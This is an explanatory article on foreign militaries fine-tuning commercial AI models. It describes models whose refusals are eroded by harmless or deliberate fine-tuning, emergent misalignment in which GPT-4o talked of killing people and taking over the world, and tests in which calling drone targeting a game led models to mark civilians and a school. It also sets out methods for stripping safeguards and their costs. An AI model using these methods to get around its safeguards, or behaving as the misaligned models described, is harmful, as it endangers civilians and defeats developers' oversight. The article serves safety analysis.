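# What AI Developers Owe When Foreign Militaries Fine-Tune Their Models

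## What does a foreign military get when it fine-tunes a developer's model?

Armed forces now fine-tune commercial AI models, training them further for military work. The developer, the company that first trained the model, has already decided what it should refuse, how cautious it should be and when it should defer to people. Fine-tuning can change all of that, and a foreign military can often do it where the developer cannot monitor it. Working out what the developer then owes, and to whom, involves export law, the law of war and ethics as much as computer science.

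The practice is already common among friendly states. Mistral (2026), a French AI company, describes work with Singapore's defence ministry on fine-tuned models that support decisions in areas such as mission planning. Meta, the American owner of Facebook, has opened its Llama models for national security work to nine allied countries, NATO and the institutions of the European Union. Its global affairs chief, Kaplan (2025), announced this in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*.

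### Weights, safety training and fine-tuning

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, takes in text and produces text in reply. Nearly everything particular about its behaviour comes from its weights, a long list of numbers, often billions of them. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, describes weights as the values a model learns in training to meet an objective its developers specified. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and a program measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has that file and suitable computers can run, copy or alter the model.

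After this first stage, a model will continue almost any text, including a recipe for a bomb. Developers therefore add safety training, in which they train the model on examples and ratings of the behaviour they want. This training builds the developer's alignment choices, its decisions about how the model should behave, into the weights. The easiest of these choices to notice is refusal, where the model replies that it will not do what the user asked. A commercial model might refuse to help plan an attack, or might answer but add a warning and advice to have a person check the result.

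Fine-tuning repeats the same procedure on a finished model with someone else's examples. The customer collects pairs of a prompt and the reply it would like, say an intercepted radio message and the summary that a good analyst would write. Each round of training then changes the weights by the rule

θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

where θ stands for the weights, L measures how far the model's replies differ from the customer's examples, ∇L is the direction in which that difference grows fastest, and η sets the size of the step. In this basic form L covers the customer's examples and nothing else. The model has no separate, locked store of rules. Its refusals are patterns in the same numbers that the customer is now adjusting, and they last only as far as the adjustments happen to leave them alone. They can weaken even when nobody set out to remove them, as the experiments in the next section show.

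Customising a model appeals to a military because, as NTIA points out, it takes far less skill, money and computing power than training one from scratch. The agency expects the gap to widen. The military gets a general ability to read, write, translate and code that was very expensive to develop, and pays only for the final training on military tasks. It also gets the developer's alignment choices, which it may keep, loosen or overwrite. The altered version is a derivative model, and fine-tuning is only one way to make one. Without any new data, anyone who holds the weights can also merge the model with another, or store the weights at lower precision so that the model fits on a smaller machine.

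Besides refusals, developers have logs, filters that scan prompts and replies, staff who investigate suspicious accounts, and the power to close an account. These controls are part of the service through which people normally use the model, so they don't come with a copy of the weights.

### Four routes to an adapted model

A military can obtain a model, or the knowledge encoded in it, in four ways. They differ mainly in what the developer can still do afterwards.

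| Route | What changes hands | Can the developer see the use? | Can it update the model? | Can it end access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloading open weights | The weights, as a public file | No | Only by publishing a new version, which the force can ignore | No |
| Licensed weights on the force's own premises | The weights, or a machine that runs them, often with engineers' help | Only what the customer shows it | Only if the customer installs the update | It can end support and the legal right to use; a working copy may remain |
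| Hosted fine-tuning | Use of a tuned model that stays on the provider's computers | The host can, within limits; a developer that is not the host may see nothing | Yes, or the host can | Yes, or the host can |
| Distillation | The model's answers, which then train a different model | It sees the questions, and never the new model | No | It can block accounts, but cannot recall answers |

Meta presents the first route as a security advantage. Kaplan writes that because a government can download Llama, it does not have to send sensitive data through an outside AI provider. It can fine-tune the model on its own national security data, run it at several levels of classification and put it on devices in the field. Each of these advantages also keeps Meta out of the government's use of the model. NTIA notes that developers who release weights widely cannot take them back or moderate their use,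 and removing a file from a download site does little once people hold copies they can pass on. Mistral once released a model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing network designed so that no single party controls it. Meta's list of approved countries therefore gives permission but does not physically stop a military that isn't on it from using the same file. Researchers linked to China's army, for example, built a chatbot on an early Llama model.

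A developer that licenses its weights under a negotiated contract at least knows who has them. The fullest public example is from Singapore. Mistral's *Building sovereign defense AI* describes the company's work with DSO National Laboratories, a defence research body with more than 1,800 engineers and scientists, on a model for Southeast Asian languages. The two teams shared a development environment, which gave Mistral a close view of the work while they built the model. But DSO wanted AI that would run entirely on its own premises and keep working without any outside vendor, and it valued the know-how it gained as much as the model. The project went beyond fine-tuning, since the partners trained a new model together, and it left DSO better able to build the next one alone. A second phase concerns small reasoning models for autonomous systems in the field. According to Asia Pacific Defence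 Reporter, Singapore's defence technology agency has a separate agreement with Mistral that includes fine-tuning models to steer drones from camera images and spoken or written instructions.

Some on-premises systems never connect to an outside network. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* advertises an "air-gapped" option, built to stay permanently disconnected from the internet and from Google. A NATO agency bought this system in 2025 to keep sensitive data under its own control and on NATO territory, according to Google Cloud (2025). The announcement describes analysis and data security and does not mention fine-tuning, but much military fine-tuning would take place on disconnected systems like this one. A military that can copy the weights out of the machine has more freedom than one that can only run the model, and whether it can copy them depends on how the vendor built the system.

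With hosted fine-tuning, the customer uploads examples and the host trains the model. The customer never receives the weights. The tuned version stays on the host's computers for that customer's use alone, so the host can keep checking for misuse. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes extra steps to detect harmful content in the training data and in the tuned model's output. Microsoft says the service also filters prompts and replies once the model is in use, and may select samples for review, sometimes by people, when its software detects signs of abuse.

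Two details in Microsoft's documentation weaken this picture for a military customer. First, a customer can apply for "modified" monitoring, and a defence ministry with classified data has an obvious reason to do so. If Microsoft agrees, it no longer stores prompts for human review, though software may still check them and Microsoft may limit access if it finds severe or repeated abuse. Second, Microsoft often hosts models it did not develop. When a customer tunes an OpenAI model on Microsoft's service, OpenAI cannot see the prompts, the replies or the training data, so only Microsoft is in a position to notice if the customer has trained away OpenAI's alignment choices.

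Hosting also limits how long the tuned model lasts. OpenAI's *Deprecations* states that fine-tuned models on its platform will run only until the company retires the underlying model, and OpenAI has scheduled the tuned versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo for shutdown on October 23, 2026. OpenAI is also closing self-serve fine-tuning. Organisations new to fine-tuning lost access in May 2026, and remaining customers will be unable to start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. Microsoft sets its own schedule, and its blog post *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) told current customers that they could keep tuning those two OpenAI models on Microsoft's service.

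Distillation doesn't require the developer's weights or cooperation. Engineers ask a strong "teacher" model questions and use its answers to train a weaker "student". AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, describes an example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a second OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to fine-tune a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, without access to OpenAI's weights.

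The student model learns selected skills from the teacher model but not its full range. It doesn't reliably learn to refuse what the teacher would refuse, because the engineers choose which answers to keep and can leave the refusals out. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that models made by illicit distillation are unlikely to retain safeguards, and that they could end up in military and intelligence systems, among other places. Anthropic sells access to its models and has a commercial interest in stopping the practice, but its reasoning holds up even for a reader who doesn't trust the company. Chinese military researchers have already trained defence systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). The developer can intervene only while the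 questions are arriving, and Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, judged that the leading American companies monitor for misuse "with mixed success".

### The parties, and who counts as foreign

A single deployment can involve half a dozen organisations. Suppose a defence contractor fine-tunes Llama for the German army and runs the result on a cloud company's servers. Meta trained the original model and wrote its licence. The contractor chose the examples that changed the model's behaviour. The cloud company holds whatever logs exist, and the army decides how to use the model's answers. Kaplan's list of partners for bringing Llama to US allies includes both cloud companies, such as Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Microsoft, and defence contractors, such as Lockheed Martin, Anduril and Palantir. In other cases one organisation has several roles. In Singapore, for example, DSO helps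 train the models it supplies to the country's armed forces.

At least two governments are involved as well as the companies. The developer's home government can restrict exports and may influence which customers the developer accepts, even where no licence is needed. Meta, for example, says it will consider further countries "in consultation with the US government". The foreign government commands the military and is accountable for how it fights.

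The same military can be foreign to one developer and domestic to another. Marchandon (2026) reported in *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* that France's defence ministry has an agreement under which Mistral will fine-tune models on defence data and run them on French infrastructure. The ministry is a domestic customer for Mistral, but it would be a foreign military to the American company that develops Llama if it fine-tuned that model.

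The word "foreign" also covers very different relationships. Britain is a treaty ally of the United States. Singapore has no alliance with France, though the two cooperate closely. China is a rival, and Anthropic does not sell commercial access there, citing national security. Developers usually treat these cases differently, with reason. But relations between states can sour, and model weights already on a foreign military's servers will still run afterward.

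### Four sources of obligation

When people say that a developer "must" or "should" do something about all this, they may have any of four things in mind.

Legal duties bind a developer whether or not it agrees to them. The main example is export control, the rules under which governments license the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, explains that an AI model can fall under these rules as software or as technology, for instance if it was "specially designed or modified" for a controlled military item. SIPRI adds that how the rules apply to models is open to interpretation, and that some companies may not realise they are exporters. Other legal duties fall primarily on states. The Geneva Conventions oblige states to respect the law of war and ensure respect for it. Whether a company can become complicit when its customer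 breaks that law is a separate question.

Contracts, including the licence that comes with downloaded weights, the terms of service for a hosted model and the purchase agreement with a ministry, bind only those who accept them. A developer's published commitments, such as a usage policy or a public statement about which customers it will serve, are promises that it made alone and can usually revise alone. Companies often write their usage policies into their contracts, which lets them enforce those policies against customers.

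A developer's moral responsibility depends on what it contributed, what it could foresee and what it could reasonably have prevented, not on any of these documents. Kaplan places responsibility for ethical and lawful military use on the countries that deploy the models. Those countries are clearly responsible, but the developer can be too, because two parties can share responsibility for the same harm.

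The four often conflict. Distillation is not illegal in itself, AsiaOne notes, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' output to train competing systems. Even the legal position is disputed, since American officials have warned that some distillation could amount to theft of intellectual property. Llama's terms prohibited military use in November 2024, but Meta announced that month that American defence agencies and their contractors could use the model, Mobile World Live reported.

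Open weights produce the widest gap in export controls. According to SIPRI, these controls generally exempt software and information in the public domain, a rule governments wrote with scientific publishing and ordinary retail software in mind. As a result, a developer may need a government licence to give a military version of its model to one friendly laboratory, even under contract and with its own engineers present, but may not need one to post general-purpose weights that any army can download.

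## What happens to the developer's alignment choices after fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning can leave a developer's refusals intact, weaken them or remove most of them, and it is hard to predict which from the customer's intentions. Researchers have badly damaged models' safety training using harmless data. An American company that fine-tuned a model for soldiers had the opposite problem, because the model still refused nearly all the difficult questions soldiers might ask.

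### What the training objective leaves out

For a set of prompts x, each paired with a desired reply y, the quantity L that fine-tuning reduces, called the loss, is usually

L(θ) = − Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)

where p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives reply yᵢ to prompt xᵢ. An example adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gives the desired reply a probability of 0.5, and only 0.11 if the probability is 0.9.

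If an army trains a model on 10,000 radio messages and their summaries, the loss measures only how well the model summarises those messages. Two tuned versions could summarise equally well even if one refuses to help plan an attack on a hospital and the other helps. Their losses would be identical, so nothing in the procedure favours the version that refuses.

Anyone who wants to keep the earlier behaviour has to add a term for it:

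L_total(θ) = L(θ) + λD(θ)

Here D measures how far the tuned model's replies to a set of safety prompts have moved from the original model's, and λ sets how heavily that movement counts. One standard choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a single prompt x is

Σ_y p(y | x; θ₀) log [ p(y | x; θ₀) / p(y | x; θ) ]

with θ₀ standing for the original weights. D is the average of this over the safety prompts, and it is zero if tuning changed none of the replies. If the original model refused a request 99% of the time and the tuned one refuses it half the time, that request contributes about 0.64 (counting only two possible replies, refusing and complying). Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, prove that this same quantity equals the alignment a model has lost, on the idealised assumption that the original behaved exactly as its developer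 wanted. But the extra term covers only the prompts somebody thought to include, and a customer that holds the weights can leave it out.

### How harmless data weakens refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave the first clear evidence that this matters in practice. They collected 330 harmful requests for uses that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibited, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2 on Alpaca, a popular set of ordinary instructions and answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave fully harmful answers to about 18 of the requests (5.5%) before fine-tuning and about 105 (31.8%) afterwards. Llama-2 went from one to about 53. Refusals weakened most in certain categories, including malware and fraud.

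A host that screens training data for harmful content would have found nothing wrong with Alpaca. Mixing in examples of proper refusals, a simpler alternative to adding a term to the loss, helped only partly. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses fell to 19.7% with 500 such examples and was 22.1% with 1,000, still four times the rate before fine-tuning. Deliberately removing the safeguards cost Qi and colleagues less than 20 cents.

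Those models are now obsolete, but newer work finds the same weakness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) began with safety-trained models that complied with almost no harmful requests. After tuning on 100 harmless examples, the worst affected complied with 85.7% of them. Accuracy on a science quiz fell by only about 10%, so a customer who checked only the tuned model's competence might well miss the change.

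Guo and colleagues traced the failure to the model's last layers, the final stages of computation before it produces words. They read the model's internal state layer by layer and found that the signal for refusing survived the tuning and still grew through the later layers. But the signal for complying now rose earlier and higher, so the model complied. This explains why the damage was easy to reverse. A few safety examples restored the refusals, and starting each reply with a refusal-style phrase cut harmful compliance by half without retraining. To test the popular theory that a handful of unusual examples does the harm, they trained separately on the examples that conflicted most with safety, the ones that conflicted least, and a random selection. All three broke the refusals to a similar degree, so a customer can't rely on removing a few bad examples.

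Springer and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. A model has billions of weights, and its safety behaviour is sensitive to changes in only a few directions among them, so an update for an unrelated task should almost always miss those directions. At first it does. For a small change Δθ in the weights, the alignment lost is roughly

½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

where F is a matrix that records how sharply the safety behaviour responds to movement in each direction. Training follows a curved path, though, and under the conditions Springer and colleagues set out, the path bends towards the sensitive directions. Movement along them grows at least with the square of training time t. The loss depends on the square of that movement, so it grows at least as fast as t⁴, which means that doubling the training time early on multiplies this minimum by 16. They could not test the bending directly, because computing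 it for real models is too expensive. Guo and colleagues also describe the starting point differently. In their measurements safety training makes this part of the model flatter, and the sharp sensitivity returns only during the customer's tuning.

Neither account implies that every tuned model loses its refusals. Springer and colleagues scored harmfulness from 1 to 5 after tuning two small models. Training on 100 school mathematics problems raised a Qwen model's score from 1.24 to 3.42, but a Llama model's only from 1.11 to 1.38. With a method that trains a small set of added weights, the Llama model's score was 1.10, which is an exception to their statement that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness.

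### Emergent misalignment

A model that has lost its refusals complies with harmful requests. In emergent misalignment, training on one narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones, even when the user's requests are harmless. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats these as related but distinct failures, and a customer who tests only for refusals could miss emergent misalignment.

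Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that they trained several models on programming answers that contained security flaws. The models wrote insecure code, but they also gave toxic answers to general questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o talked of killing people and taking over the world, none of which was in the training data. Secure code did not produce the effect. The same flawed code mostly did not produce it either when the researchers presented it as material for a security course, which suggests that the models learned something about the intent behind the examples as well as their content.

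The misbehaviour was intermittent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives the original rates as 20% of answers on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. The second figure is fairer because they chose the eight questions afterwards for their interesting results.

The largest follow-up makes the problem look narrower still. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then trained 12 open models twice each. Only two, both with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned both times. Three others did so once. They asked versions of one of the two, DeepSeek-V3.1, to finish a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. The version trained on insecure code described hunting the person down with a gun, while the one trained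 on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship.

Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models usually learn the task before they become misaligned. In five of the seven affected training runs, stopping early avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. But somebody has to run the tests that show when to stop, and those tests cover topics the customer was not training for.

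Researchers still disagree about why the effect spreads. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* argues that models already contain something like a bad character, which narrow training brings out. Blocking the internal pattern behind this character during training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding the pattern to an untuned model produced misaligned answers in up to 45.4% of cases. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that some questions draw more misaligned answers than others, and that the original model's internal state partly predicts which ones. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* treats the disagreement as unresolved because each theory is based on different models and training data.

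Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that a defence ministry that tunes a model to refuse less could end up with one that deceives its users and sabotages systems. They did not test that case, and military documents may have quite different effects from the code and medical material they used as training data. The possibility is serious enough to justify testing, and a ministry that finds misalignment should be careful about how it uses the model's output. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model write sequences of numbers, removed any with sinister associations, and trained another model on the rest. The second model could become misaligned too. A force that uses one tuned model to produce training data for the next could pass on a fault that nobody reading the data would see.

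### EdgeRunner's test of military refusals

Most of these experiments used civilian data and questions. In March 2026 EdgeRunner AI, an American company that builds language models for the military, published *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026), a study of the questions soldiers ask. US Army veterans wrote 221 questions for it without help from AI. The main author had served 20 years in the special forces. The questions had to be realistic, common and likely to trigger a refusal.

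The company put them to 31 general-purpose models and three military ones. Software searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't", and a second AI model then judged whether the reply was a refusal, an evasion or an admission of ignorance. The general-purpose models' answer rates ranged from 1.5% to 66.7%.

| Model | Answer rate | Questions answered, out of 221 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | about 147 |
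| EdgeRunner Medium, tuned from Mistral Small 3.2 | 63.7% | about 141 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.3% | about 120 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | about 103 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | about 9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.0% | about 7 |
| EdgeRunner 20B, tuned from gpt-oss-20b | 3.0% | about 7 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | about 3 |

The test shows well how much developers differ and how much can depend on settings. One version of xAI's Grok 4.1 answered 58.1% of the questions with step-by-step reasoning off and 16.6% with it on. These figures don't show how often a model would refuse in ordinary military work, because the veterans picked questions they expected to cause trouble. An answer also counts whether or not it is correct.

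Claude 4.5 Sonnet returned a blank reply to about 28 questions, which FitzGerald and colleagues attribute to filters that run alongside the model and are separate from its weights. They expect that a military could fairly easily deploy the model without such filters.

Most surprisingly, EdgeRunner 20B, a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b tuned for military tasks, answered no more of the veterans' questions than the original model. On 1,500 machine-written variations of the questions, the two models' answer rates were again close, at 22.1% and 20.7%. Tuning for military work did not by itself remove the refusals. Deliberately removing them then raised the answer rate to 69.5%, or about 154 of the veterans' questions, while scores on other military tasks fell by an average of 2%.

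The effect of fine-tuning varies a great deal with the model and the training method, which may be why this seems to contradict the research on harmless data, where 100 ordinary examples could undo a model's safety training. OpenAI may also have trained these particular refusals unusually firmly. A developer can't predict the outcome from the customer's purpose, and it won't learn the outcome if it never sees the tuned model.

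EdgeRunner Medium answered far more, but this doesn't prove that tuning removed its refusals, because the study did not include the untuned Mistral model, which may have been just as willing to answer. The foreign military can also be American. If the US Army used EdgeRunner Medium, the alignment choices in question would be those of Mistral, a French developer.

### Target identification before any tuning

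Some limits are weak even in unaltered models. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) reports tests that the company, an independent evaluator, ran on commercial models in November. The models had to mark targets in drone pictures, most of which were synthetic and showed a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine that included civilians, medics and ambulances. According to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026), Vals tested 14 models from eight developers.

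*You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that every model Vals tested marked targets at least some of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 each marked at least one target 71% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so 6% of the time. When Vals told GPT-6 Astra that the task was a video game, its rate rose to 92%. These rates measure willingness to mark any target, and some of the targets were legitimate. But Vals found that the models often marked civilians, ambulances and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated.

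In another exercise, the models classified drone images by whether people were visible. A strike followed each positive classification, and the model then received the result. Most models continued the task after results showed casualties.

The third exercise used real satellite images of Minab in Iran, where a school stands beside a military complex. An American strike on the school in February 2026 killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in about 22 of 32 trials (69%). Three OpenAI models never marked it at first, but marked it in 28% to 41% of trials when Vals presented the task as a game.

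Vals did not measure how accurate the models would be in a working weapon or whether their choices complied with the law of armed conflict. It also did not ask them to decide whether to strike, which models typically refuse to do, and it judged general-purpose models too slow for live targeting at present. Its results still matter to a developer because they show that a customer may be able to get past some of a model's limits without fine-tuning it.

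They also show that refusals can correspond only loosely to the harm at stake. The older OpenAI models in EdgeRunner's study refused nearly all the veterans' written questions, while GPT-6 Astra would mark targets once it treated the battlefield as a game. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the comparison is rough, but whether a model refuses seems to depend heavily on how the request looks.

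Filters outside the model could help. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) argued in September for such safeguards on the company's platform, including a new classifier, a program that detects dangerous requests. Two months later, Vals reported that no classifier had blocked any of its requests to any developer's model. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic responded that the requests broke its rules and that it was working on further safeguards.

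### Lawful questions and unlawful ones

FitzGerald and colleagues argue that refusals put soldiers at risk, because soldiers work in danger and under time pressure and may need to know how terrorists operate to defend against them. If a model refuses to explain how insurgents attack convoys, soldiers in a convoy go without information that could help protect them. The Pentagon has also asked developers for fewer refusals.

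The argument is strong but limited. GPT-5 Nano left about 218 of the 221 questions unanswered, and FitzGerald and colleagues regard every question as legitimate. Such a model is not separating lawful requests from unlawful ones, and a military already has lawyers, rules of engagement and a chain of command to do that. Still, EdgeRunner has a commercial interest in the conclusion, and its study counted refusals without measuring how they affected soldiers in the field, who may or may not have a manual or a colleague to consult instead.

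The same change also weakens refusals of requests that nobody defends. When EdgeRunner raised its model's answer rate to 69.5%, refusals of harmful prompts with no military content fell from about 95 in 100 to 57. FitzGerald and colleagues say that military models should keep many safety behaviours, such as those against harassment and unlawful impersonation, and should lose only those that interfere with a mission. Their intervention was less selective. They regard it as a stopgap and propose giving military models a complete round of later-stage training that never teaches the unwanted refusals.

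Better training might narrow the gap but can't close it, because legality often depends on facts outside the prompt. A request to list a building's weak points reads the same whether the building is an ammunition store or a school. Once a military has trained its model to answer such requests, protecting the school depends on the people and procedures around the model, or on safeguards designed to survive fine-tuning, if developers can make them work.

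### Honesty, restraint and deference

Researchers count refusals partly because they are easy to count. A developer also chooses whether a model should admit that its evidence is thin, point out that a target might be a clinic, and stop when a commander tells it to. EdgeRunner's published results provide little evidence about these behaviors. The company tested general reasoning, instruction following, and knowledge of subjects such as combat medicine and logistics.

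The closest test of honesty was TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice quiz about popular misconceptions. EdgeRunner's model scored 13% lower on it after its refusals were deliberately removed, compared with an average drop of 2% on military tasks. That is a warning sign, although a model could do well on the quiz and still give an officer false confidence in weak intelligence. Schreiber and Goldstein did test for deception and attitudes to authority, and GPT-4o became markedly more deceptive, but this was after training on insecure code. Vals tested restraint, but in models not tuned for military use.

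Deference would be the hardest of these to test, because a model that obeys an officer's unlawful order defers to its commander but not to the law. Whoever writes the test must decide which answer is right, and the developer and the foreign military may disagree. The developer may also not get to see the test. EdgeRunner keeps its tests of military knowledge private for national security reasons and lets only US military members and civil servants ask to audit them, so Mistral cannot request an audit.

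## Can safeguards be built that survive the customer's fine-tuning?

Some safeguards can survive a customer's fine-tuning, but not every customer's. Developers can leave specialised knowledge out of a model, so that a customer who wants it must put it back, but they have not found a way to make a model keep refusing requests once a determined customer has the weights. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, call the protection of open-weight models an unsolved problem. An armed force is harder to design for than most customers because it has money, experts and data, and often wants the abilities a safeguard would withhold.

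### Tamper resistance depends on who is tampering

Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives deliberate changes to a model's weights. A claim of tamper resistance means little without a threat model, which describes who alters the weights and with what data, computing power and skill. Hardware that keeps the customer from accessing the weights is a different approach.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an adversary who could change the weights freely but had only enough computing power for perhaps 500 steps of fine-tuning. They excluded adversaries with a large share of the computing power used to train the original model, because they could train a new model without safeguards. They also required the protected model to stay useful, because otherwise a developer could defeat every adversary by replacing the weights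 with random numbers.

Whether safeguards survive depends on the customer's intent as well as their resources. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a "safety regime", where customers may wear safeguards down by accident, from a "security regime", where motivated people set out to remove them. Accidents are common, since even harmless training data can damage refusals. A defence might work well for a customer who wants to keep the safeguards but fail completely against one who doesn't.

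### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues' method, TAR, rehearses the tampering before release. The developer starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. A program fine-tunes the model as an adversary might, measures how much of the harmful ability has come back, and adjusts the original weights so that a similar attack would achieve less. It repeats this many times with different simulated attacks. The objective is

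min_θ  λ_TR · E_a[ L_TR(a(θ); D_TR) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain)

Here θ is the weights the developer will release, and a(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack a. D_TR is a set of examples from the harmful domain. L_TR is low when the attacked model still lacks the harmful ability, and E_a averages it over all the simulated attacks. The second half protects useful ability, measured on D_retain, a set of ordinary text. The two λs set the balance between the halves. Making λ_TR very large will make the model harder to tamper with, but probably also less capable.

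L_retain has two parts of its own:

L_retain = E_x[ L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_θ₀(x)‖² ]

L_LM is the usual error in predicting the next piece of a text x. The other part measures how far the model's internal state h on that text has moved from its state before this training began, when the weights were θ₀.

The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. Tamirisa and colleagues held the simulated adversary back for its whole run by rewarding uncertainty, so that the attacked model spread probability widely across possible next words. Maximizing the adversary's error, the more obvious choice, worked less well because the model learned to produce enormous errors only for the first few steps of an attack, after which the adversary quickly recovered.

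They tested TAR against up to 26 attacks and reported that it withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. But *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) left TAR out of its comparisons as resource-intensive and delicate, and noted that earlier evaluations had found it weak against fine-tuning and harmful to the model's fluency. One possible reason for the weakness is that the formula averages over attacks the developer thought to simulate, and the customer can try others.

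### Disrupting the model's internal representations

Circuit breaking changes how a model processes dangerous material internally. The developer runs two sets of text through the model, one harmless and one dangerous. Training keeps the model's internal state unchanged on the harmless text. On the dangerous text, it pushes the internal state until it is at right angles to its original direction, which is meant to scramble the information that later layers would have used.

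Circuit breaking works well as long as nobody changes the weights. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models protected this way on ordinary text unrelated to biology, the protection soon wore off. They suspect that training applied after a model has learned something rarely removes that knowledge from the weights, so further training makes it accessible again. A military customer could therefore undo circuit breaking without trying to, for instance by fine-tuning a model on logistics reports.

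### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep models from learning dangerous biology in the first place by removing documents related to it from the training data. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). The strictest filter dropped every document flagged by a keyword search, a little over 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A gentler version used a second program in the final stage to keep flagged documents that were harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

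The filtered models knew much less about dangerous biology and performed as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on the kind of material that had been filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best earlier defences. Training on ordinary text, which had undone the protection from circuit breaking, did not give them the missing knowledge.

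These results have limits. For safety, the tests used multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless biology as a stand-in for weapons knowledge. Rosati and colleagues later got one of the filtered models above 60% on the standard version of the quiz in about 126 steps, far fewer than 10,000. The two findings aren't directly comparable, because O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that a model could guess, while always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the standard version. Still, the gap is wide enough that a developer shouldn't quote the 10,000 steps as a guarantee.

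The filtered models could also use an answer when given a passage that contained it, so filtering doesn't protect against documents that the customer supplies. Circuit breaking helped with this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination worked against a customer who both retrained the model and gave it the material.

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a customer who has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a model could reverse O'Brien and colleagues' filter with less than $100 of computing. They ran their own test on models that read protein sequences instead of sentences. They trained these models without virus proteins, then measured the cost of restoring the missing ability. For the largest model, with 3 billion weights, it cost between $47 and $79.

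Newer methods make safeguards harder to undo. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes removing individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. In the largest models tested, this set back learning of the filtered subject as much as cutting training compute more than 7,000-fold would have. Filtering documents was equivalent to a cut of about 30-fold. But the 7,000-fold figure measures how little the model learned originally, and fine-tuning can teach the missing material much faster than one would expect from it.

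Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured that directly, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They filtered out medical documents, then used some of them to make the model worse at predicting medical text, taking one such step after every 50 ordinary training steps. The table shows how much medical text each model needed in fine-tuning to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

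| Model size (weights) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then unlearning after training | Filtering with suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.16 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
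| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

Suppression multiplied the work about threefold in the smallest model and twentyfold in the largest, which is encouraging because commercial models are far larger than any of these. The customer's task is still easy in absolute terms, since two million tokens is roughly 1.5 million words, or fifteen to twenty books. The method also removed some knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject, though much less than it removed of medicine. A developer that suppressed weapons knowledge this way would have to check what else the model had lost.

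### Slowing harmful fine-tuning

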